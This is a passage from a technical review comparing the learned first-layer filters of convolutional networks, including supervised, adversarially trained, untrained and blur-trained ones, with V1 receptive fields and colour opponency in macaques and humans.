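All three networks had learned oriented filters at several scales. The supervised filters tended to have a high spatial frequency and a narrow bandwidth, meaning that each responds to only a small range of stripe widths. Narrow bandwidth is another way of describing too many stripes. A Gabor function responds at half its peak or more to frequencies within $0.187/\sigma_x$ of its preferred frequency $f$. Relative to $f$, this distance is

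$$\frac{0.187}{\sigma_x f}=\frac{0.187}{n_x}.$$

At $n_x=0.4$ the frequency range is $0.53f$ to $1.47f$, or about 1.5 octaves (an octave is a doubling of frequency). At $n_x=0.8$ it is only 0.7 octaves. The supervised network therefore errs in the same direction as the sparse coding models Ringach tested.

The adversarial and layerwise filters were closer to the macaque cells in number of stripes, but adversarial training produced fewer compact, unoriented filters than either of the other methods. The layerwise filters matched the data best overall. Apart from some outliers, they were distributed much like the macaque cells in the (n_x, n_y) plane, including the blobs near the origin, and their phases came nearest to the two clusters at even and odd symmetry. No network fully reproduced the phase distribution.

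These judgements come from plots, with no statistic measuring the distance between the distributions, and 64 filters is a small sample. If 60 filters survived the screening and fell at random into five equal phase bins, each bin would hold 12 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. The appendix shows one network for each method, so it is unclear how much the filters depend on the random initial weights.

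### Distortions from the kernel, the stride and the processing

The 11-pixel kernel has room for fewer stripes when they are wider. If the envelope has to fade out within 5 pixels of the middle, $\sigma_x$ can be at most about 2.5 pixels. Then $n_x$ can reach $2.5/4\approx0.63$ for stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, but only 0.31 for stripes that repeat every 8 pixels. A V1 neuron that prefers coarse stripes has no such limit, because its receptive field can be large enough to hold several of them. Any training method that lowers a network's preferred frequency will therefore also reduce the number of stripes in its filters and move the filters towards the origin of the plane. The better stripe counts of the adversarial and layerwise filters may result largely from their lower frequencies, and some of the "blobs" near the origin may be parts of coarse stripe patterns that don't fit in the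 kernel.

The stride affects how many filters a network needs for stripes of each width. If a filter's stripes repeat every 16 pixels, its next response, 4 pixels along, is a quarter of a cycle further on, so one filter gives both an even-symmetric and an odd-symmetric view of the same stripes. If the stripes repeat every 4 pixels, every response falls at the same point in the cycle, and the network needs a second filter with a different phase to get the other view. A stride of 4 should therefore increase the share of fine filters in all three networks. It does not explain why the phases cluster, because any two phases a quarter of a cycle apart would work, including 45° and 135°, which both fold to 45°.

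Some evidence suggests that a smaller stride helps a model of the visual cortex. *Deep neural networks capture texture sensitivity in V2* (2020) reduced AlexNet's first stride from 4 to 2, which shrank the second-layer receptive fields from 67 to 39 pixels across and improved the match to recordings. Because this changed both the field sizes and the sampling, the result does not show which mattered.

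Converting the filters to grey is reasonable if it is done by adding the weights for red, green and blue. In a grey image the three values at each pixel are equal, so the response to it is

$$\sum_{i,j}\big(w_R+w_G+w_B\big)(i,j)\,I(i,j),$$

and the summed weights are exactly the filter's receptive field for grey images. A conversion that weights green more heavily, as standard formulas for brightness do, would give a different pattern. Either way the result can mislead about what a filter is for. A filter with a positive red patch and an equal negative green patch sums to nothing, and a Gabor function fitted to the faint remainder describes noise. The conversion also treats the networks unequally, since adversarially trained edge detectors are often black and white already and lose little.

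Using a grey version of the layer may also bias the filter sizes. Bartsch (2024), in *Exploring Neural Representations in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex Through Data-Driven Models*, found that colour signals have a coarser spatial scale than brightness signals in the part of macaque V1 that serves the centre of gaze. If colour filters in networks are also coarser, the grey version leaves out a disproportionate share of the layer's coarse patterns.

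Discarding poor fits could affect the comparison most. The appendix does not report how many of the 64 filters were removed, or whether the number differed between networks. The share could be large, since only 48 of the 96 first-layer filters were selective for orientation in the version of AlexNet used for the stride experiment. Ringach excluded cells mainly because their recordings were unstable, whereas this screening removes the filters that look least like V1 receptive fields, so it most improves the apparent match to V1 for the network with the most poor fits.

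### Predicting V1 responses

Parthasarathy and colleagues also used the Brain-Score procedure to measure how well the networks predicted the responses of 102 macaque V1 neurons. The monkeys had seen 225 synthetic textures and 225 noise images with the same mix of spatial frequencies. The layerwise first layer explained about 2 to 4 per cent more of the variance than the networks trained without adversarial methods, and about as much as two adversarially trained ones. This ranking only roughly matches the filter shapes. The supervised network comes last of the three on both, but the adversarial network predicted the neurons about as well as the layerwise one despite lacking round filters.

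The scores are slightly biased toward the layerwise network, because its patch size and cropping strength were the settings that predicted V1 best among those tried. Each score also comes from the network's best layer, which for the deeper networks may not be the first. A supervised AlexNet's score could therefore come from a layer whose filters were not included in the shape comparison.

Two hand-built models predicted V1 better than any learned network. The steerable pyramid is a fixed set of filters at four orientations and five scales, with 40 channels that act as simple cells and 20 as complex cells. VOneNet puts 256 fixed Gabor channels in front of an AlexNet, half acting as simple cells and half as complex cells, with settings drawn from distributions that physiologists measured in macaques. VOneNet therefore starts with information about V1 that the other networks would have to learn.

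Parthasarathy and colleagues suspect that the main reason is the size of the learned filters. They found that the layerwise network predicted the neurons best when its 224-pixel input covered 8° of the visual field, or 28 pixels per degree. At that resolution, an 11-pixel filter spans 0.39°. It can hold 1.6 cycles of a grating at 4 cycles per degree, but only 0.4 of a cycle at 1 cycle per degree, which is too little to distinguish stripes from a gradual change in brightness. The stripes in the steerable pyramid's filters double in width at each scale, so its coarsest filters are 16 times as wide as its finest.

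Results from VGG-19, an image classifier with even smaller filters (all 3 × 3), fit this explanation. According to *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* (2019), its first layer explained 31 per cent of the explainable variance in V1 and its fifth layer 51.6 per cent. This could mean that V1 performs much more nonlinear processing than physiologists had thought. *How many non linear computations are required for CNNs* suggests instead that the first layers of VGG-19 did badly because their filters were tiny compared with the images. Miao and Tong (2023), in *Convolutional neural network models of neuronal responses in macaque V1*, likewise argue that nonlinear processing in V1 is limited.

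The hand-built models may also lead because both include complex-cell responses. A regression on rectified filter responses can imitate a complex cell only if the layer happens to contain similar filters at several phases. *Object recognition in primates* provides indirect evidence that such nonlinear steps matter. Its simple-cell model classified images worse than a model of the LGN when it lost the rectification that removes negative responses, but the experiment did not test how well the models predict neurons. Enlarging the kernel of a learned layer and, separately, adding complex-cell channels would distinguish the two explanations.

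A single kernel size also cannot reproduce how receptive fields grow with eccentricity. *FOVI* (2026) describes a network with retina-like sampling whose receptive fields increase in diameter roughly linearly with eccentricity, and more steeply in higher layers. Unlike methods that warp the image before filtering it, this sampling does not distort the shape of the fields.

### Robust networks and spatial frequency

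If coarser filters account for much of the gain from adversarial training, robust networks should also prefer lower frequencies when tested with gratings. In *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) showed gratings of ten orientations, ten frequencies and ten phases to standard and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. They recorded the preferred frequency of every channel in the layer that best predicted V1, an early-to-middle layer rather than the first. They then compared each distribution of preferred frequencies with that of macaque cells by measuring the largest gap between the two cumulative curves, and a smaller gap gave a higher score.

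Adversarial training raised the score of ResNet-50 from 0.763 to 0.817 and that of ResNet-18 from 0.771 to 0.790. The standard deviation over repeated experiments was between 0.03 and 0.04, so the second gain is about half a standard deviation. The adversarially trained networks had more channels tuned to about 3 cycles per degree than the standard networks did. Both had many channels tuned to the highest frequency tested, but macaque V1 has few cells tuned to that frequency.

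That highest frequency was 56 cycles per image, or 8.75 cycles per degree if an image covers 6.4°, as Kong and colleagues assumed. With the 8° that suited the layerwise AlexNet, it would be 7 cycles per degree. The assumed image size shifts the whole distribution, so comparing two versions of a network is more reliable than comparing either with the macaque.

Across 40 networks, accuracy on adversarially altered images correlated with V1 predictivity (R = 0.772) and less strongly with the frequency score (R = 0.544). The frequency score also correlated with V1 predictivity (R = 0.663). These networks differ in architecture as well as training, so the correlations alone cannot show that lower frequencies cause better predictions.

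Kong and colleagues also compared how response variance is spread across principal directions. If the variance along the $n$-th direction falls as $n^{-\alpha}$, a code with $\alpha$ below 1 is in theory vulnerable to tiny changes in the image, because too much of its activity reflects fine detail. In macaque V1, $\alpha$ was close to 1. In the adversarially trained networks, it was higher than in the standard ones but still far below 1.

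Later researchers have not settled on robust networks as models of V1. The 2025 preprint *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* models V4 with an adversarially trained ResNet-50, but models V1 with the first layer of ConvNeXt, another image classifier.

### Training on blurred images

Training on blurred images changes a network's frequency preference, even without adversarial training. People often see blurred images, because peripheral vision is coarse and the eye takes time to refocus, whereas the photographs in training sets are almost all sharp. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, trained eight convolutional networks on grey images in three ways. Standard training used only sharp images. In the weak-blur condition, which they based on measurements of defocus during everyday tasks,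 69.4 per cent of images were sharp and most of the rest were only slightly blurred. In the strong-blur condition, they used Gaussian blur widths of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels equally often.

In tests with gratings, the standard networks preferred the highest frequencies, the weak-blur networks intermediate ones and the strong-blur networks the lowest. Blur also broadened the bandwidth in most networks, particularly in the middle layers. Strong blur improved the prediction of V1 neurons on Brain-Score (p = 0.0054), and both weak and strong blur improved it on a second macaque dataset with thousands of images. The monkeys had seen only sharp images, so the benefit did not come from matching the test conditions. The strong-blur networks also resisted adversarial changes somewhat better. In one test their accuracy was 12.04 per cent, against 4.47 per cent for the standard networks. This fits the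 idea that both kinds of training act partly by reducing reliance on fine detail.

Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, trained AlexNet on 16 broad categories and blurred half the images with a Gaussian 4 pixels wide. This blur leaves only 7 per cent of the contrast of stripes that repeat every 11 pixels, the coarsest that fit a full cycle within one filter, so a filter has to respond to broader gradients to be useful on the blurred images. The first-layer filters shifted towards lower frequencies, judged by eye. The correlation between first-layer responses to the sharp and blurred versions of the same picture rose modestly, from 0.76 to 0.84.

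A network can learn to cope with blur without changing its first layer. When Yoshihara and colleagues replaced that layer with VOneNet's fixed Gabor filters and trained the network on blurred pictures, the later layers still learned to respond similarly to sharp and blurred pictures.

The categories may matter as well as the images. An AlexNet trained on 1,000 categories had finer first-layer filters than one trained on 16, which Yoshihara and colleagues attribute to the need for local detail to tell similar categories apart. The amount of training is another possible cause, because the 1,000-category task had many more photographs than the 40,517 in the 16-category task. Either way, the fine stripes of the standard supervised AlexNet partly reflect its designers' choice of task and data, and a supervised network trained on something else could be closer to the macaque cells.

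## Untrained networks and the question of what learning adds

Changing how a network is trained alters its early filters, but does not show how much of their likeness to V1 depends on training. One test is to examine an untrained network, whose filters are grids of random numbers. Any remaining likeness must come from the architecture, which applies small filters, a ReLU and pooling in the same way across the whole image.

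### An untrained network and four learning rules

Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Match Backpropagation at V1*, ran this test on a small network whose first layer has 32 filters of 3 × 3 pixels. The study compared an untrained copy with copies trained under four learning rules on 8,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of 32 × 32 pixels. Backpropagation, the standard rule, passes the classification error backwards through the network's own weights, while feedback alignment passes it through fixed random weights. Predictive coding adjusts each layer to reduce a local prediction error, and spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) changes a connection according to which of its two units fires first. Many researchers consider the three alternatives to backpropagation more plausible as models of learning in the brain.

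The brain data came from three people who viewed 720 photographs of objects during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. Leutenegger resized the photographs to 224 × 224 pixels and averaged each first-layer channel over all positions, so that 32 numbers described each photograph. He measured the representational similarity between these descriptions and the activity patterns in V1.

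| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Similarity to V1 | Gabor-peakedness of filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.053 | 1.73 |
| STDP | 57.4% | 0.027 | 1.79 |
| Backpropagation | 75.0% | 0.022 | 1.99 |
| Predictive coding | 56.7% | 0.012 | 1.73 |
| Feedback alignment | 38.8% | 0.009 | 1.82 |

The untrained network matched V1 best, although it classified images no better than chance. Its lead over the network trained with backpropagation was 0.031 (95 per cent interval 0.019 to 0.043), and rose to 0.034 after Leutenegger removed the part of the similarity that raw pixels explain.

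All these scores are low. A correlation of 0.053 accounts for about 0.3 per cent of the variance in the ranked distances between images. One person's V1 distances correlated with the average of the other two people's at only 0.051, so the data could barely separate a good model from a mediocre one.

### How the untrained advantage disappeared

In the first version of the study, which used 32-pixel images, the untrained network (0.071) and the network trained with backpropagation (0.072) matched V1 about equally well. Leutenegger's follow-up, *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026), found that the untrained network trailed by 0.001 at 32 pixels, the size used in training, but led by 0.030 at 224 pixels. The average brightness of each photograph alone matched V1 as well as the untrained network did (0.054).

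A third study, Leutenegger's *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026), traced the untrained networks' lead to how the scans were processed. Each voxel, the small block of tissue that fMRI measures as a unit, has its own average response. Leutenegger had subtracted each voxel's average over the whole experiment, but the responses to all 720 photographs came from a single scanning session with a different average. This left an offset in every voxel that was common to all the photographs.

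An offset shared by all response patterns can make unrelated patterns look alike. Suppose three voxels respond to one photograph with (4, −2, −2) and to another with (2, 2, −4), which gives a correlation of 0.5. Subtracting their average, (3, 0, −3), leaves (1, −2, 1) and (−1, 2, −1), which are exact opposites with a correlation of −1. Without this subtraction, the distances between photographs mostly reflect how strongly each one drives the common pattern, which in V1 depends on contrast. Overall response strength also dominated the untrained network's distances, more than the trained network's, so the untrained network appeared to match V1 better.

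Removing the session's average pattern cut the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005. Leutenegger then predicted that the same kind of offset would give the untrained network an advantage in the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains scans of eight people. With that dataset's standard normalisation, the untrained network trailed in all eight people, by 0.012 on average. With unnormalised responses, it led in all eight, by 0.116.

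Regression avoids the problem because it fits a separate constant for each voxel, which absorbs the offset. With regression, the trained network predicted responses better than the untrained one in both datasets. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, with each channel averaged within a 4 × 4 grid of squares, the median correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.395 for the trained network and 0.342 for the untrained one. A baseline of only brightness and local contrast in the same 16 squares reached 0.417. Training therefore improved the match with V1 in these data, but the test is poor evidence about the shapes of receptive fields because such a simple baseline predicted responses better than either network.

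The result also held for six larger architectures in the same dataset, all of which matched V1 better when trained on ImageNet than when untrained. A discrepancy between the datasets remained when Leutenegger used Euclidean distances, which a common offset cannot affect, because the untrained small network kept a lead of 0.023 in the first dataset but had none in the second.

### Small kernels, small images and brain scans

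The filter analysis also has limits. The Gabor-peakedness score is the strength of the strongest grating in a filter's Fourier transform divided by the mean strength. Backpropagation raised it from 1.73 to 1.99, about half a standard deviation. In every condition, the filters looked like patches of colour rather than stripes.

A higher score means little for a 3 × 3 filter. Its Fourier transform has one coefficient for uniform weights and four pairs for gratings, which can only be horizontal, vertical or diagonal and repeat every two or three pixels. If the score uses these nine coefficients directly, random weights score about 1.7 on average and a perfect grating scores 4.5, but a filter with nine equal weights, which has no stripes, scores 9. Even a perfect set of 3 × 3 gratings would lack the range of orientations and stripe widths found in V1.

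The kernel size and the use of colour are likelier reasons for the lack of striped filters than small images alone. Bertoni's follow-up to the LGN-CNN also used CIFAR-10, but in greyscale and with 7 × 7 filters, and those filters became oriented. Kernel size also complicates the comparison with the scans, because a 3-pixel filter spans 9 per cent of the width of a 32-pixel image but only 1.3 per cent of a 224-pixel one.

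fMRI adds another limit, since each voxel pools many neurons with different preferred orientations. In the follow-up on image size, a bank of Gabor filters correlated with V1 at only 0.012 to 0.027. Yet fixed Gabor filters predicted single macaque neurons better than any learned network in the comparison by Parthasarathy and colleagues. The early stage of a trained ResNet-50 was about ten times as similar to the Gabor bank as the untrained network was, but it matched the scans less well. Because the Gabor bank itself did so badly on this test, the ResNet-50 result does not show that Gabor-like filters are unimportant in V1.

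### The argument from convolution

Hadji and Wildes (2020), in *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters*, argue that the architecture also determines which filters training finds. An oriented bandpass filter responds to stripes of one tilt and a limited range of widths, as a Gabor function does. Their argument starts with what happens when a wave $e^{iux}=\cos ux+i\sin ux$ passes through any filter $h$:

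$$\int e^{iu(x-a)}\,h(a)\,da=e^{iux}\int e^{-iua}\,h(a)\,da.$$

Convolving a wave $e^{iux}$ with any filter gives the same wave multiplied by a number that depends on the filter and the frequency $u$, so waves are eigenfunctions of convolution. A wave extends across the whole image, but a network's filters are local. Multiplying the wave by a window $w(x)$ that fades away from its centre gives a local function, $w(x)e^{iux}$. With a Gaussian window, its real and imaginary parts are a pair of Gabor functions, one even-symmetric and one odd-symmetric. Hadji and Wildes conclude that a network trained to represent its input as fully as possible will learn such filters in every convolutional layer, whatever the images and the learning rule.

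However, the equation holds for every filter $h$, including a single pixel or random noise, so it does not favour any particular one. The need to represent the input fully does not single out Gabor functions either, since nine filters that each copy one pixel of a 3 × 3 patch can represent every possible patch. The argument still has to explain why training should produce filters that are compact in both position and frequency, and why the convolutional networks of Lindsey and colleagues developed round receptive fields when one layer was narrow.

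Hadji and Wildes tested their prediction by fitting a Gabor-like function to every filter in every convolutional layer of AlexNet, ResNet-50 and VGG-16 and measuring the typical error per weight. In AlexNet, the median error was below 0.04 in the first layer and below 0.02 in later ones. An error of 0.04 corresponded to adding about 6 per cent noise to an ideal Gabor-like filter. The fits were worse in the first layers of ResNet-50 and VGG-16 and improved sharply after that.

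The test lacks its most important control, a fit to the random filters of untrained networks. Without it, it is unclear how much of the good fit comes from learning and how much from the flexibility of the function. Many of the filters have only nine weights, which a Gabor-like function can follow closely even when they are random. The error also depends on the size of the weights. Halving every weight in a filter halves the error of its best fit without changing the filter's shape, and the paper does not describe correcting for this. Smaller weights could explain why the fits improve after the first layer of VGG-16, whose filters are all 3 × 3.

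### Oriented cells from noise

Hadji and Wildes also cite Linsker's *From basic network principles to neural architecture* (1986) as evidence that oriented filters can form without structured images. Linsker simulated several layers of cells, each sending local connections to the next. A Hebbian rule strengthened a connection when the activity of the two cells it joined was correlated. Cells selective for orientation emerged without input from the environment or any rule specifying an orientation.

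The structure came from the wiring, as Davey, Grayden and Burkitt (2018) explain in *The impact of propagation delay in a Linsker-type network*. Cells that lie close together receive input from overlapping patches of the layer below, so they share some of the same noise. If connection strength falls off as a Gaussian of width $\sigma$, the responses of two cells a distance $d$ apart have a correlation of

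$$e^{-d^2/4\sigma^2},$$

which is 0.78 at $d=\sigma$ and 0.11 at $d=3\sigma$. Learning in the next layer picks up these correlations. Cells with opposed centres and surrounds appear first, and oriented cells appear in a later layer. The outcome also depends on constants that regulate the growth of the connections. *Emergence of radial orientation selectivity* (2022) analyses the same network mathematically to determine when a change in these constants alters the receptive field.

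Linsker's simulation therefore learns without images. Linsker (1990) notes in *Perceptual Neural Organization* that macaques have orientation-selective cells at birth, before any structured visual experience, and the simulation could help to explain this.

### Simple cells from random wiring

Ringach proposed in 2004 that simple cells could arise without learning. In *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?*, the neuroscience blog xcorr summarises the idea. Fibres from the LGN reach V1 in an orderly map of the visual field, and long connections within the cortex use more resources, so a V1 neuron takes its inputs from a small neighbourhood. Ringach's model samples a few of these nearby inputs at random.

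Two inputs are enough to show why this can work. Ignore the surrounds and treat each LGN field as a round bump, positive for an ON-centre cell and negative for an OFF-centre one. An ON and an OFF input side by side produce a light region next to a dark one, which is an odd-symmetric simple cell. If the inputs lie a distance $d$ apart, the response to a grating of frequency $f$ is proportional to

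$$|\sin(\pi f d\cos\theta)|,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the line joining the inputs and the direction across the stripes. The response is zero when the stripes run parallel to that line. Two inputs of the same sign instead give a single blob. If ON and OFF cells are equally common, half of all random pairs have opposite signs. The resulting mixture loosely resembles the blobs and edge detectors in the macaque data.

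Such a pair is broadly tuned. Its response to coarse gratings is still half its maximum at 60° from the preferred orientation. A field with several long, parallel stripes needs many inputs of the right sign in the right places, which random choice seldom provides. Random wiring is therefore a more convincing explanation for weakly tuned cells than for the whole macaque distribution.

The model also offers a biological counterpart to the repeated filters of a convolutional network. xcorr points out that with random local wiring, every cell will have similarly tuned cells elsewhere in the visual field, although no two cells share weights. Learning from natural input could then refine this random wiring. An untrained convolutional network differs because its random filters act on raw pixels, whereas Ringach's random connections combine inputs that already have smooth ON and OFF fields.

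### What images and training add

Receptive fields change with visual experience, which neither noise nor random wiring explains. Kittens that see mainly one orientation develop more cells tuned to it, and AlexNet's filters shift to lower spatial frequencies when it is trained on blurred photographs. These results fit an account in which wiring and spontaneous activity produce the first oriented cells and visual experience then adjusts them.

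Evidence from higher visual areas also supports a role for training. In the lateral occipital complex, a region that responds to objects, Leutenegger found that the network trained with backpropagation scored higher than the untrained one, by 0.012 with 32-pixel images and 0.011 with 224-pixel images. This advantage remained after the network's responses were standardised, whereas the untrained network's lead in V1 did not. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* compared trained and untrained versions of nine architectures with scans of the human inferior temporal cortex, and the trained versions matched better. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues found that the representations a model acquires latest in training align with the areas of human cortex that expand most during development.

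In the Natural Scenes Dataset, the trained network's advantage in regression was 0.054 in V1 and only 0.022 in an object-selective region, so the common summary that architecture explains V1 and learning explains higher areas is too simple. Untrained networks can also do well with enough features. ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study* describes work by Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner, who added orders of magnitude more random features to the last layer of untrained networks before comparing them with visual cortex. A good score shows less about any single unit when the regression can draw on more features.

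### What a Gabor-like filter can diagnose

Gabor-like filters appear after supervised classification, adversarial training, layerwise learning without labels, independent component analysis and sparse coding. Hebbian learning from noise also produces oriented cells, and random wiring can produce them without learning. A Gabor-like filter is therefore not enough to identify the task, data or learning rule that produced it.

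Bayes' rule shows how little such a filter adds. For two explanations $A$ and $B$ and a Gabor-like filter $G$,

$$\frac{P(A\mid G)}{P(B\mid G)}=\frac{P(G\mid A)}{P(G\mid B)}\cdot\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

If $A$ produces such filters with probability 0.9 and $B$ with probability 0.8, observing one moves even odds only to about 53 to 47 in favor of $A$. The evidence is weak because both explanations predict the filter. An observation that is likely under one explanation and unlikely under the other, such as the share of blobs in a model's population of receptive fields, is much stronger evidence.

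Responses can also distinguish models whose filters look alike. *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* trained a linear autoencoder, an autoencoder with a simple nonlinearity and a sparse coding network on the same million patches of natural images. All three learned oriented, Gabor-like filters. When tested with gratings, the sparse coding units were the most selective for orientation, because they compete with one another, so a unit's response depends on more than its own filter. Macaque simple cells cover the full range of selectivity, and some are more selective than a single filter followed by a fixed nonlinearity can be.

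## Colour in first-layer filters and in the early visual pathway

Ringach's recordings and most of the network comparisons used grey patterns, but a first-layer filter in an ordinary image classifier has separate weights for red, green and blue. In many trained networks, colour is the easiest way to sort the filters by eye, because some are colourless stripes and others are coloured blobs.

### The colour split in AlexNet

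The original AlexNet had 96 first-layer filters. The network did not fit in the memory of one graphics processor (GPU), so Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues split it between two, with 48 of these filters on each (*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2012). Second-layer filters received input only from the first-layer filters on their own GPU, and the two halves first exchanged signals at the third layer. After every training run, the first-layer filters on one GPU were largely colourless and those on the other largely coloured, although which GPU had the coloured filters varied. *Branch Specialization* describes the two groups as black-and-white Gabor filters and low-frequency colour detectors.

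Flachot (2022), in *On the Color Vision of Deep Neural Networks*, analysed 35 AlexNets to measure how regular the split is. He gave each first-layer filter an angle from 0° (responds only to colour) to 90° (responds only to brightness), with 45° meaning that it responds equally to both. Roughly half the filters fell on each side of 45°. In 32 of the 35 networks, the filters on the two GPUs differed in colour more than expected by chance. Networks with a cleaner split classified images slightly better (r = 0.41), but accuracy varied by less than half a per cent across all 35.

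The missing connections probably explain the sorting. A second-layer filter that detects a corner has to combine several oriented filters, and it can reach only those on its own GPU, so it helps if filters that work well together are on the same GPU. However, the missing connections do not explain why there are two kinds of filter. In *Color for object recognition*, Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2021) found that the early filters of VGG-16 and VGG-19, which have no such division, also tended to respond either to colour or to brightness.

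The statistics of photographs offer a better explanation, because the red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together. Suppose each value has variance 1 and each pair has correlation $\rho$. The covariance matrix then has the eigenvalue

$$1+2\rho$$

in the direction (1, 1, 1), which is brightness, and $1-\rho$ in every direction at right angles to it, which are differences of colour. With $\rho=0.9$ these are 2.8 and 0.1, so brightness accounts for 93 per cent of the variance. A network that removes correlations from its input would therefore separate brightness from colour. Flachot's colour filters also clustered around the two colour axes that a principal component analysis of the training photographs gives, though the clusters were clear only in the pooled filters of all 35 networks.

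The same figures show that 45° is a generous boundary for a colour filter. A filter at 45° weights brightness and colour equally, but in such photographs brightness would cause 28 times as much variance in its response to uniform patches as colour would.

### Opponent signals and the parvocellular and magnocellular pathways

The primate retina has three types of cone, called L, M and S because they are most sensitive to long, medium and short wavelengths. According to *Steady-State Visual Evoked Potentials Elicited from Early Visual Cortex*, colour-selective ganglion cells compare L with M, or S with the sum of L and M, and pass these two "cone-opponent" signals to the LGN.

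L and M cones have similar sensitivities, so their signals are nearly the same. For the red, green and blue light of a typical screen,

$$L\approx0.31R+0.64G+0.05B,\qquad M\approx0.15R+0.76G+0.09B.$$

If $R$, $G$ and $B$ have pairwise correlations of 0.9, L and M have a correlation of 0.998. Sending both L and M would mostly repeat the same information. The difference $L-M\approx0.16R-0.12G-0.04B$ isolates the small part that depends on colour.

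Opponency also ties colour to spatial scale. A cell whose centre adds L signals and whose surround subtracts M signals has the response $L_c-M_s$. In a black-and-white pattern, L and M both equal the brightness $b$, and the response is $b_c-b_s$, which is zero for uniform light. In a pure colour pattern, where $L=c$ and $M=-c$, the response is $c_c+c_s$, which is largest when the colour is uniform. The same cell therefore responds best to fairly fine patterns of brightness and to coarse patterns of colour.

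Physiologists call such cells single-opponent. Double-opponent cells, which are common in V1, also compare colours at different places. Their response is roughly $(L-M)_c-(L-M)_s$, which is zero for uniform colour and large at a border between red and green. *Cortical Double-Opponent Cells in Color Perception* reports that single-opponent V1 cells respond best to colour patterns coarser than 0.5 cycles per degree.

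*The spatial transformation of color in the primary visual cortex* (2001) found that many macaque V1 neurons responded strongly to both colour and brightness, others preferred brightness, and only a few preferred colour. *The physiology and psychophysics of the color-form relationship* puts double-opponent cells at 30 per cent of V1, and most of them are tuned to orientation. The few cells that prefer colour are unoriented. *The mechanism of human color vision and potential implanted devices* cites a figure of up to 64 per cent for colour-selective cells in layers II and III of V1, but colour selectivity is a broader category than double opponency.

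The LGN also has two kinds of cell in separate layers. Magnocellular cells, which receive input from parasol ganglion cells, have large receptive fields and mostly ignore colour. Parvocellular cells, which receive input from midget ganglion cells, have small fields and mostly respond to colour. Magnocellular cells also prefer flicker about twice as fast as parvocellular cells do (summarised in Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues, 2025, *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction*). The two pathways begin to mix in the cortex.

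### The share of colour-tuned units in networks

The share of a network's units that count as colour-tuned depends heavily on the measure. In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) studied VGG-M, a classifier with 96 first-layer filters. For each unit, they averaged up to 100 of the image patches that activated it most strongly. Their index is the angle between the main direction of colour variation in this average and the grey axis, divided by 90° to give a value from 0 to 1. By this index, 40 per cent of first-layer units and 30 per cent of second-layer units were colour-selective, compared with around 20 per cent in deeper layers. The network clearly relied on colour, as its error rate rose from 27.50 to 51.12 per cent when the test images were grey.

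Their index describes a unit's favourite patches rather than its response to colour, so a filter that responds only to brightness could seem selective for blue if most of its best patches showed sky above a dark horizon. *A Long Skip Connection for Enhanced Color Selectivity in CNN Architectures* describes another index from the same group, which tests the unit directly by comparing its responses to colour and greyscale images. The choice of images also matters. Flachot reports that Engilberge and colleagues found fewer than 15 per cent colour-sensitive units in every layer of AlexNet and VGG-19, and he attributes the low figure partly to test categories, such as planes and sheep, that have no typical colour.

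Flachot and Gegenfurtner avoided averaging by using only the patch that activated each unit most. They divided this patch into segments by colour and changed the colour of one segment at a time. In the first layer of AlexNet and the fourth layer of the VGG networks, where receptive fields are about 10 pixels wide, many units were double-opponent. In the first VGG layers, whose filters are only 3 × 3, most colour units responded to one hue across the whole field. The coloured half of AlexNet's filters therefore includes detectors of colour borders as well as plain blobs.

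Studies of convolutional networks disagree about how hue tuning changes with depth. Rafegas and Vanrell (2017), in *Color Representation in CNNs*, found opponent axes in the first layer and a wider range of hues after it, and they compared these stages to V1 and V2. In the networks of Flachot and Gegenfurtner, early units preferred many hues, but the preferences narrowed with depth until most lay on one blue-orange axis. In macaques, the range of preferred hues widens instead. LGN cells prefer two axes, V1 cells a wider range of hues, and V2 cells no particular axis. *Representation of Cone-Opponent Color Space in Macaque Early Visual Cortices* likewise found that patches of cortex preferring different hues became more equal in size from V1 to V4.

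### Opponency in RGB

Harris, Mihai and Hare used a definition closer to the physiologists' in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*. They called a unit colour-opponent if some hues raised its response above its response to a black image and others lowered it below that level. They tested a colour version of the bottleneck networks of Lindsey and colleagues. When the bottleneck layer had one channel, nearly all its units were colour-opponent, and most were also spatially opponent. In the next layer, which models V1, colour opponency fell as the bottleneck narrowed, whereas many oriented cells in the real V1 are colour-opponent.

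A weakness of this definition is that a ReLU unit's bias can determine whether it counts as opponent. A first-layer filter that adds red and subtracts green, with a bias of zero, gives 0 for black, a positive response for red and 0 for green, so it counts as non-opponent. With a bias of 0.5, green lowers the response from 0.5 to 0, and the same filter counts as opponent. Harris and colleagues found no opponent units in networks with random starting weights and concluded that training creates the opponency. But if the biases started at zero, as they often do, the baseline is zero in every layer and no unit can meet the definition. Their other control is more informative. Random weights with the same mean and variance as trained ones produced some opponent units, but these were not concentrated in the narrow layer as they were after training.

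The most common opponent axis in the trained networks ran from green to magenta, which compares the green channel with red and blue together, whereas the L–M signal of the LGN compares red mostly with green. When Harris and colleagues rotated all hues in the photographs by 90° and retrained the networks, most units still preferred pure RGB colours, the ones nearest the rotated position. A smaller group shifted the full 90°, from orange-red to green. The RGB format therefore determined most of the opponent axes, and the colours of the photographs determined the rest.

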